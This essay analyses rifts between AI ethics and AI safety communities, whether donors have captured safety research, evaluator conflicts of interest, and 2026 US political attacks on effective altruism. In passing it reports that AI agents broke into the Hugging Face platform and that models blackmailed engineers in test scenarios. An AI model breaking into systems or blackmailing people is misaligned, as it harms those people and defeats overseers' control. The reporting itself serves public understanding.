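Häggström thinks that if there must be a conflict, AI ethics and AI safety should be on the same side, against the accelerationists. Both communities want developers to proceed carefully and accept outside rules. He borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in December 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it face the same obstacle, which is that companies do not know how to control their systems. Users had just learned to make ChatGPT produce racist slurs and drug recipes despite its safeguards.

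Other alliances are possible. At a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued together that AI poses no existential risk, against Bengio and Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute. Häggström counts LeCun as an accelerationist and Mitchell as an AI ethicist.

Torres proposes a third grouping, which puts AI safety and accelerationism on one side and AI ethics on the other. In Häggström's account, Torres expects safety advocates to join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment, and sees superintelligence as a Western and colonial project. Häggström first found this grouping absurd but now concedes that it has some basis, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction and went on building more powerful models. Torres's objection is stronger against those companies than against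 campaigners who want to stop them.

Ethics researchers have other reasons to hesitate about an alliance with safety advocates. Bender rejects the idea of a "schism" between the fields because it implies that they were once united, according to an extract published by OODA Loop. If they never were, safety advocates would have to justify a new partnership, not the restoration of an old one. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to the pause letter, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors attribute harm to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. They would see an alliance that included those corporations' safety teams as an alliance with their opponents.

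They could also fear that the larger and richer partner would set the agenda. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that groups which merely share a platform may cite each other's concerns as rhetorical cover without changing their own priorities. For instance, a safety organization could mention discrimination in its appeals but spend nothing on it. Cooperating on specific measures reduces this danger because each side can check what it is getting. Independent audits and legal liability, which many accelerationists oppose, would help both people harmed by current AI systems and people worried about future ones.

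## Whether funders have captured the agenda

Ethics researchers who fear that safety groups would dominate an alliance often suspect that donors already dominate those groups. Left-wing magazines and Trump administration officials who attack safety funders share this suspicion. Funders have captured a research agenda when their interests, rather than researchers' judgment, determine what researchers study or publish.

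A funder can have priorities without capturing anything. A charity that pays only for cancer research has not captured medicine if its grantees think cancer is worth studying and remain free to report that a treatment failed. Three tests help to separate capture from ordinary funding:

- Do funders choose the topics?
- Would researchers work on something else if they had other money?
- Do unwelcome results stay unpublished because of who is paying?

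Most of science would meet the first test, so meeting it is only weak evidence of capture on its own. The second test shows whether money has overridden researchers' own preferences. The third matters most, because suppressed results mislead everyone who relies on the research.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, makes the third test easier to meet. It argues that capture begins when dependence on a funder makes a group less able to report findings that threaten the funder, even if no such finding has come up yet. By analogy, a drug company that pays the institute evaluating its drugs creates a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest. Under this definition, a captured group's results could still all be correct.

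### Who chooses the topics

AI safety research that depends on grants meets the first test. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, for example, listed five necessary criteria for new benchmarks. Any funder might require that a benchmark be difficult, measure what it is supposed to measure and follow good scientific practice. The other two criteria were relevance to global catastrophic risk and a focus on AI agents, so a well-designed test for biased lending would not have qualified.

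Coefficient Giving has since taken a more active role. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it closed a call for proposals to give its staff more time for strategy and headhunting. Researchers answering an open call propose their own ideas within the funder's limits, whereas a funder that headhunts often starts with the idea and looks for someone to carry it out.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He thinks the best measure of concentration is whether anyone could replace the main funder if it withdrew, and for many grantees nobody could. He has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A funder can influence a plan this way without seeing it. Lewars advises wealthy donors and manages a fund, so he would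 benefit if donors spread their money more widely, and he tells readers to discount his advice for that reason.

Coefficient Giving accepts much of this criticism. In 2025 it acknowledged holding a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots. It also said that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, sometimes declines projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding. For instance, some conservative groups working on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. Coefficient estimated that it could usually find opportunities for outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

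More funders would reduce this dependence but create another risk. If each funder has a 5% chance of mistakenly backing a harmful project, the project has a 5% chance of going ahead with one funder, but about a 23% chance with five who decide independently. Lewars replies that a small number of large funders could share their assessments, while a single funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

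Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes the harsher argument that the money mainly sustains a community. It reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025 went to long-term and existential risk, compared with about $150 million for global health and development. These figures show the priorities of Coefficient's donors, but the researchers who received the money may share those priorities.

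### What the published research shows

*AI Safety for Everyone* is the best evidence that most research on safe AI does not concern the catastrophes donors fear, as it presumably would if donors controlled it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found 2,666 papers in two academic databases and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They screened the titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383.

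The review sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common were noisy data and unusual inputs, followed by a lack of monitoring and badly specified systems. The least common type, "undesirable behavior", included some of the questions closest to fears of losing control, such as whether an AI system would accept correction and what it would do if it could change its own code.

Researchers also had varied motives. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh connect much of the research to older work on keeping aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. They worry that treating AI safety as a project to prevent extinction will exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons.

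However, their method favored this result. The first search accepted papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it included many engineers with no connection to effective altruism. The review also left out forums and most preprints, so it tended to miss the work that donors influence most. Researchers at independent nonprofits depend more on safety donors and can publish on a forum or their own website. University researchers need peer-reviewed papers for their careers, and many have salaries that do not depend on those donors.

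The review's search also ended in 2023, before the large increases in Coefficient's giving. The review is good evidence that donors had not captured all research on safe AI by then, but it cannot show whether they had captured the research they funded.

*Whose Safety?* covers a later period and reaches a more critical conclusion. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro attribute the dominance of AI safety partly to money and political influence.

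Their definitions produce some of the contrast. They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put research on discrimination under ethics. Each paper could belong to only one category, so one mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics. They also worked from titles and abstracts, which rarely name a funder. Safety research would probably have grown after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 even without new donations, because researchers now had widely used language models to study.

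### Whether researchers would choose something else

The second test is hard to apply because funders and researchers often share beliefs before any funding is given. Joe Carlsmith led the Open Philanthropy team that investigated the beliefs behind its choice of causes, including how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his move to Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran Open Philanthropy, also works at Anthropic.

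The same funder pays for places where such people meet. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of $23.2 million to support the Centre for Effective Altruism and $1.1 million for Asterisk, a magazine that covers the movement's interests. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

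*EA Safety* (Rao, 2026) treats the philanthropy, the research community and parts of the AI industry as a single "formation". Rao argues that its members are good at expressing uncertainty within a model, for example by giving a risk a probability of 60% instead of 80%. Rao finds them less willing to doubt the model itself, including its assumptions about which futures matter and who should set priorities. A funder would not need to pressure researchers in such a group, since they would choose similar topics anyway.

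That would not count as capture under the second test. But the same donors also paid for courses and fellowships that may have helped form researchers' beliefs. Asking researchers what they would do with money from other sources would miss any such earlier influence.

Research with human subjects provides more direct evidence, because many researchers want to do more of it than they can. Bo and colleagues conducted a survey and interviewed 17 experts. In every research area they compared, survey respondents valued studies of people more than they practiced them. Lack of funding scored 2.3 as an obstacle on a scale from 0 to 4, behind only lack of time at 2.6.

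One interviewee had a complete proposal for a $300,000 neuroscience study of how people work with AI, but abandoned it after losing a major grant. Another estimated that a computational paper cost less than $1,000. A third said that work in the field could take ten times as long as other studies and still involve fewer people.

Money is only part of the explanation. Researchers have to find suitable participants, exclude fraudulent ones and wait for ethics approval, and by then a company may have replaced the model they wanted to study. Some interviewees' supervisors discouraged research with human participants. One doctoral student described disguising social questions as ordinary AI research to satisfy an adviser who cared about benchmarks.

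The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested in human research than their colleagues. Two said their laboratories gave them enough support, and one who reviews grants had seen funders become more open to social research. Still, the interviews show how a budget can change what researchers do even when no donor wants a particular answer. A funder that counts papers or wants quick results will favor benchmarks over studies of people. On the second test, the interviews are evidence that funding affects the choice of method, but not that donors' interests decide the conclusions.

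### Shares in the companies under evaluation

A donor's interests are easier to identify when the donor owns part of an AI company. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism is too closely tied to the AI industry to restrain it, and too willing to let AI take over from people. Williams wants humanists to lead instead.

Safety donors have a conflict of interest when they hold shares in AI companies and also fund the groups that evaluate those companies. If an evaluator finds a serious danger, the company may have to delay a product, and the donor's shares may lose value.

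Giving the shares to charity does not fully solve this problem. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. They can no longer profit personally from it in the usual way, but if the vehicle still held the whole stake, a 20% fall in the share price would leave $100 million less for grants. A donor who cares about those grants still has a reason to want the price to rise.

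Anthropic's employees could create a similar conflict on a larger scale. Karnofsky has written that many of them have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to nonprofits that might review the company. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 requires external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. It is less clear whether a large donation from an employee would give a reviewer such an interest.

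*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* explains how employees' donations could favor some groups without anyone planning it. Employees might give to organizations whose work they know and respect, such as those that study alignment or test models for the company. Probably few would give to PauseAI, which wants to stop the development of more powerful models. The first kind of organization would grow faster even if every donor acted in good faith. The post acknowledges that employees disagree with one another and that some may support their employer's critics.

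Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says that Coefficient refuses to fund her organization because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. But Coefficient might also decline because its staff think a campaign for a pause would fail or do harm. The refusal alone does not show which reason was decisive, and Elmore has an obvious stake in the matter.

Evaluators differ in how they handle the conflict. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It added that it is usually stricter in practice and has turned down donations. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI had no published policy on donations from AI company employees when Transformer reported on this in March 2026.

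*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organizations that wants AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman traced how money and staff moved between the forum's members, AI companies and effective altruist charities. Page Hedley, for instance, advised OpenAI on policy and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a major safety funder, before he co-founded Guidelight, one of the evaluators.

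Under METR's own policy, the test for a conflict is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about it would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman suggests applying this test to the whole network, and imagining that the companies sold oil or tobacco. Many people would trust such evaluators less, so the network has a legitimacy problem. But a map of connections cannot show that anyone changed a result. Former employees of AI companies understand the systems they are testing, and excluding them all might leave evaluators independent but less competent.

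### Grantees who criticize the companies

Critics of AI companies have received money from safety donors. Stan reports that Redwood Research, which relies heavily on Coefficient for funding, was one of two organizations OpenAI brought in to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. But a donor with shares in Anthropic has little to lose when an evaluator criticizes OpenAI, so criticism of Anthropic is a better test of donors' influence.

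Such criticism is common. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", which is linked to the Center for AI Safety and calls the company unsafe. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Beff Jezos, the founder of e/acc and head of a hardware company, also signed. But neither he nor the prominent scientists depend on safety grants, so their freedom to criticize is weak evidence that grant recipients have the same freedom.

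Transformer is a more relevant case. Although Coefficient is its main funder, Transformer published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and a long discussion of the conflicts around Anthropic's wealth. But readers expect such independence from journalists, and it may be harder for a research group whose next grant depends on a few people's opinion of its work.

Grantees also disagree about technical questions. Redwood's work on control assumes that a model may be untrustworthy, while Resolution is looking for reasons to trust one. These disagreements are evidence against the idea that donors impose one theory, but funders could still capture the agenda in a narrower way, by supporting debate about how to make advanced AI safe while neglecting people who think companies should not build it.

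### Company money in AI ethics

Many AI ethics researchers have financial ties to the companies they study. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' support for academics with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of research. More than half of the computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

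In 2022, Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft warned that companies could capture the research agenda of the FAccT conference. They drew on medicine and public health, where it is a recognized conflict of interest for a company to pay for the evaluation of its own products.

Both studies show that companies are in a position to influence the field. They are weaker evidence on the second test, because a professor might have studied the same subject without a company's grant. Charitable foundations also choose topics. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are more receptive to researchers who want to study discrimination than to those who want to study loss of control. By the first test alone, AI ethics is no more independent of its funders than AI safety is.

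In either field, the strongest evidence on the third test is Google's attempt to stop Timnit Gebru's paper on large language models. The paper appeared anyway. Google was acting as an employer, and an employer usually has more control over a researcher than a donor does.

The same is true of safety research inside AI companies. Managers choose the projects, pay the salaries, control access to the models and can decide what to publish. One expert Bo and colleagues interviewed, a policy manager at a nonprofit, warned that companies have a commercial reason to make their models look robust, and that people defer to the companies because they employ the best scientists. Other interviewees stressed that companies have data and talent that universities lack.

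Companies publish some results that embarrass them. Anthropic, for example, reported that its models had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar findings remain private, so even a long list of candid reports would not show that a company publishes everything important.

### The studies nobody has done

No study appears to have tested what safety researchers would work on if their money came from other funders. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 offers one way to test this, because its grantees lost support for reasons unrelated to their research. A study could compare their later topics with those of similar researchers who had other funders. If the FTX grantees changed topics more often, their old funder had probably influenced what they studied.

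Nobody has measured suppression either. In medicine, reviewers have compared drug studies paid for by manufacturers with those paid for by others, and found more favorable results in the manufacturers' studies. Researchers could make a similar comparison for AI by asking several evaluators to test the same model and checking whether those with financial ties to its developer reported fewer problems. Evaluators would also need to register each test before starting it, so that outsiders could see which tests went unreported.

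*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* makes predictions that anyone could check by about 2031. If the concern about capture is right, money from Anthropic shares will provide more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on advanced AI will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. The author would accept being wrong if most of the money came from outside the industry and the research led to binding limits on Anthropic. Slower growth would not prove capture, because donors might give less to those groups if they doubt that binding limits would work.

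## How the labels entered party politics

By 2026 the charge that rich donors were behind warnings about AI had moved from magazines and web forums into American party politics. Officials' statements and campaign donations are evidence of whether the faction names have polarized politicians and donors, and polls broken down by party are evidence of whether they have polarized voters. Politicians and donors now use the names to attack opponents, although neither party is united on AI. Voters of the two parties also disagree, but much less, and their disagreement began before the fiercest attacks.

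### The Washington fellows and SB 1047

Effective altruism became controversial in Washington because a funder linked to the movement was paying for government staff. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays technology specialists to work in government for a year or two. Its fellows worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for congressional committees that handle technology. That December, *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult obsessed with AI* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the movement's billionaires were spending heavily in Washington.

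Critics feared that the fellows would make lawmakers focus on catastrophe and neglect present harms. They also suspected that licenses for advanced AI, an idea popular in AI safety, would protect the largest companies from competitors. Bordelon's reports showed who paid the fellows, but not that the fellows changed any bill. Outside groups have also long funded congressional staff, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. Still, one fellow who understands AI can have a lot of influence in an office where nobody else does.

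The complaint was not partisan in 2023, and some critics were researchers who wanted stricter rules on discrimination. Conservatives took it up later. In November 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner ran an investigation under a headline about a nonprofit linked to effective altruism that had placed fellows in key government offices and "secured influence".

The 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, also divided people by faction more than by party. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans for these models and be able to shut them down, and the state could have sued if a model contributed to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received money from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill. Opponents used this connection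 to present the bill as the work of effective altruists.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, and Gavin Newsom, the governor who vetoed it, are both Democrats. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it, along with OpenAI, Meta, Google and Marc Andreessen's venture firm. Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Trump at the time, supported it, as did Hinton, Bengio and the actors' union. Newsom's veto and Musk's support are evidence that AI had not yet divided officials by party. A year later Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, which required large developers to publish their safety plans.

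### The attacks of September 2026

Members of the Trump administration were attacking the safety movement well before September 2026. Eva Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the president's AI adviser, blamed the public's distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks described it as a $1 billion plot by a network of effective altruist billionaires. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026, super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited money, were also using the word "doomers". They accused the safety community of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favor Anthropic.

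The attacks became much more intense after September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, announced his resignation in a series of posts about the dangers of AI. The posts had 173 million views by late September. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk then called for slower development of the most advanced systems.

On September 14 Trump replied with a series of posts. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how he called fear of AI a hoax, along with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, and accused Democrats of encouraging panic. Trump repeated the charge by telephone to technology executives and investors in Los Angeles. He had opposed AI regulation all along, but he now treated the warnings as a conspiracy against him and the country.

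*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 17 that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Early that week, a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Emil Michael, a senior defense official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, Scribner reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. His department had been in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models, which gave him a reason to dislike the company unrelated to fears of extinction.

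The following week, a memo about effective altruism by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo names Amodei and his sister Daniela, whose husband once ran Open Philanthropy, among the people who built the movement's network. It accuses the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and the interests of possible machine minds over those of Americans.

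The memo cites real connections but draws a weak conclusion from them. Members of the effective altruism movement funded AI safety, and some worry about shrimp and digital minds, but Amodei did not found the movement and has repeatedly denied belonging to it. The memo also mentions abortion and veganism without directly connecting Amodei to either. Altman and Musk, who are not effective altruists, had also asked for slower development, so the label does not explain why the warnings came when they did.

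Forlini suggests that attacking effective altruism was also a way to discredit broader anxiety about AI before it led to new laws. The movement is small, mostly left-leaning and interested in causes that many voters find odd, so it is an easier target than the idea that companies should test dangerous products. Trump's supporters aren't alone in disliking the movement. A Democratic donor who has invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

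### Who spread the attacks

To find out whether the September backlash was spontaneous, Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that promoted it. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic, sorts their posts into nine lines of attack. For example, some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", others connected AI safety to the "woke left", and others criticized the evaluator METR.

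All these arguments had been around for some time, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon's resignation. Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political organizations. They included the super PAC Leading the Future; Andreessen's firm, which helps fund such groups; and All-In, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Johnston concludes that people who accuse safety advocates of running a paid influence campaign are running a similar one.

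Johnston acknowledges that he looked mainly at Twitter, and that some of the commentators had uncertain links to the industry and others had none that were known. A few of them were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype. He also accepts that well-funded groups are working hard to spread warnings about AI and deserve skepticism too.

Johnston's sample also cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties, because he searched for accounts that were promoting the backlash. Uncoordinated critics would also have produced a sudden increase after a post with 173 million views, since they were all responding to the same news. Payments, shared instructions or identical wording would be stronger evidence of coordination. Johnston is not neutral, because he founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns against what it considers irresponsible conduct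 by AI companies. His analysis is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest amplified the labels, but weaker evidence that they coordinated.

A group called Build American AI offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI, according to Obsolete, a publication about AI. She exposed the campaign in Wired in May 2026. Her experience doesn't establish that anyone paid for the attacks in September.

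### Campaign money

Donors have divided over AI regulation more clearly than over which party to support. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state rules, announced that it had raised $125 million in 2025, with Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main backers. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million, mostly on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group hoped to raise at least $50 million.

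By these early figures, opponents of strict regulation had more than nine times the amount of Anthropic's gift and almost four times the $50 million that Public First Action hoped to raise. The figures come from announcements and plans made early in the election year, so they do not show what each side eventually spent. Both networks set up separate committees for Democrats and Republicans, which suggests that their donors did not think only one party could deliver the right AI policy.

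The division also exists within companies, so a person's employer is an unreliable guide to their politics. Brockman wanted Alex Bores, a Democratic supporter of state AI safety laws, to lose a congressional primary in New York in June 2026. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that the OpenAI employees who donated most had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. At Anthropic, employees and executives mostly agreed.

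AI safety has also become an issue between Democrats. When Scott Wiener ran for Congress, a rival tried to attack him from the left for not being strict enough on AI. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, who thought this might be the first attempt to make governance of the most advanced AI a campaign issue.

### How far voters disagree

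Polls from September 2026 show that Democrats worry more about AI than Republicans do, but that many Republicans worry too. For example, 63% of the 2,064 adults in a Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That includes 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. The total was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among those who voted for Trump, even though he called the danger a hoax.

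How much Democrats and Republicans differ on AI risk depends on the question. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks very serious. But in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, large majorities in both parties chose safety when asked to choose between safety and innovation.

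| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*, September 15–16) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Politico, September 13–15) | 70%* | 60%* | 10 points |
| Companies should pause development (Politico, September 13–15) | 58%* | 44%* | 14 points |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September 18–21) | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
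| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 24–28) | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 points |

*Harris and Trump voters.

Sampling error could account for the seven-point difference. Differences are larger on questions about how serious the risk is or whether development is too fast. A Republican can want companies to put safety first and still think the present speed is acceptable, perhaps because of competition with China. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider that competition highly important, while members of both parties agreed on keeping AI under human control and protecting workers.

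Few voters seem to take their opinions on AI from a party leader. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were not sure. About 4 in 10 Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new regulations and thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

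Even so, political differences over AI have grown since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share among conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov had published these results by September 15, a day after Trump's posts, so his attacks that month can hardly have caused the difference.

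The two figures do not show when or why liberals changed their minds. Some may have read more about AI, and others may have come to associate it with Trump and the technology executives who support him. If the word "doomer" had persuaded conservatives to dismiss the danger, their concern should have fallen. But the attacks on safety advocates may have kept it from rising.

### Whether the campaign backfired

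Forlini writes that anti-AI feeling seemed to grow after the administration began its campaign, and cites the 63% in Politico's poll. But the poll ran from September 13 to 15, so some respondents answered before Trump's posts, and nearly all answered before most of the campaign. Showing a rise would also require an earlier poll that asked the same question.

Concern may well have risen that month for other reasons. Coxon's posts and the executives' warnings came just before the attacks. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI's importance to the public grew more in one week than in the previous year. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found rising concern in Britain after the same warnings, even though the Trump administration's campaign was aimed at Americans. The warnings could therefore plausibly explain a rise in both countries.

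Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found on September 30 that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. While 73% were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival, 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Most respondents in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow development but not stop it. These opinions match neither the safety movement's central fear nor e/acc's demand for maximum speed.

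To find out whether the campaign backfired, pollsters would have to compare people who saw the attacks with similar people who did not. The attacks might have reduced concern among Trump's supporters while the warnings raised concern among everyone, and a national average would combine the two effects.

Isolating a label's effect requires an experiment that changes only the label. For *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011), Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz asked some Americans whether "global warming" was happening and others whether "climate change" was. Among Republicans, 44% said yes to the first and 60% to the second, while Democrats' answers hardly differed. Republicans' answers probably changed because they had come to associate "global warming" with their opponents.

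An experiment could test whether the label matters by describing the same AI rule, such as independent tests of new models, and attributing it to effective altruists, AI safety researchers or nobody. If the label mattered, Republican support would be lower when the rule was attributed to effective altruists. Ordinary polls do not vary the name this way. The effect would also depend on how many people recognize the name. In 2022 the research organization Rethink Priorities estimated that fewer than 7% of American adults had heard of effective altruism. More have probably heard of it since, but many voters may have first heard of the movement through the Pentagon's slogan.

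### What politics did to research

Political changes affected government research before the September campaign. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, just after the Paris summit at which Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity and not safety. The British government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

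In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The center kept the task of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and Lutnick also told it to look for hidden flaws in foreign AI systems.

The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. In March 2025 Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent revised terms to the outside organizations that did research with the American institute. In the new terms, NIST no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" and asked researchers to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It had previously encouraged them to find and correct discrimination by sex, race, age or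 wealth. NIST also dropped work on labeling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

That July, in its AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. But in the same plan it called for government research on interpretability, control and robustness, three central subjects of technical AI safety. The British institute also funded alignment research after it changed its name.

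Politicians attacked the word "safety", but most of the topics they removed belonged to AI ethics. Research on weapons or loss of control can be presented as national security work, which both governments wanted to support. The Trump administration could more easily reject research on discrimination because it already opposed diversity programs. The label "effective altruism" had little influence on these decisions, which came more than a year before the Pentagon's post.

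The effect on researchers' work is less certain. The NIST terms governed cooperation with the institute, so a university could still study fairness with its own money. Researchers can also keep a project and change how they describe it, for instance by calling a test for racial bias a test of reliability. Cancelled grants are harder to get around. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began ending awards on diversity and misinformation that no longer fitted its priorities. Those cuts reached well beyond AI, but they reduced funding for subjects that AI ethics researchers study.

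### Alliances across the parties

Members of both parties have continued to cooperate on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. The vote showed that opposition to the industry's preferred policy could unite almost the whole Senate. It doesn't measure how many senators feared extinction, because their reasons varied and included states' rights and the protection of children and musicians. That October the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

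Humans First, an advocacy group, tries to win support for AI regulation among Trump's followers. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. Effective altruists helped create the group, which led some of Trump's allies to suspect that wealthy donors were disguising their own campaign as a popular movement. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls the group a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruism movement built to deceive conservatives.

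It is fair to report on the group's origins, and conservatives who sign its letters may want to know who pays for them. But the group's origins do not show that the signatories are insincere. Bannon distrusts large technology companies for reasons that have little to do with effective altruism, and he could support the letter no matter who drafted it. As the attack on Humans First shows, the label can make such alliances harder, because conservatives who support regulation have to answer for a movement that most conservatives do not belong to.

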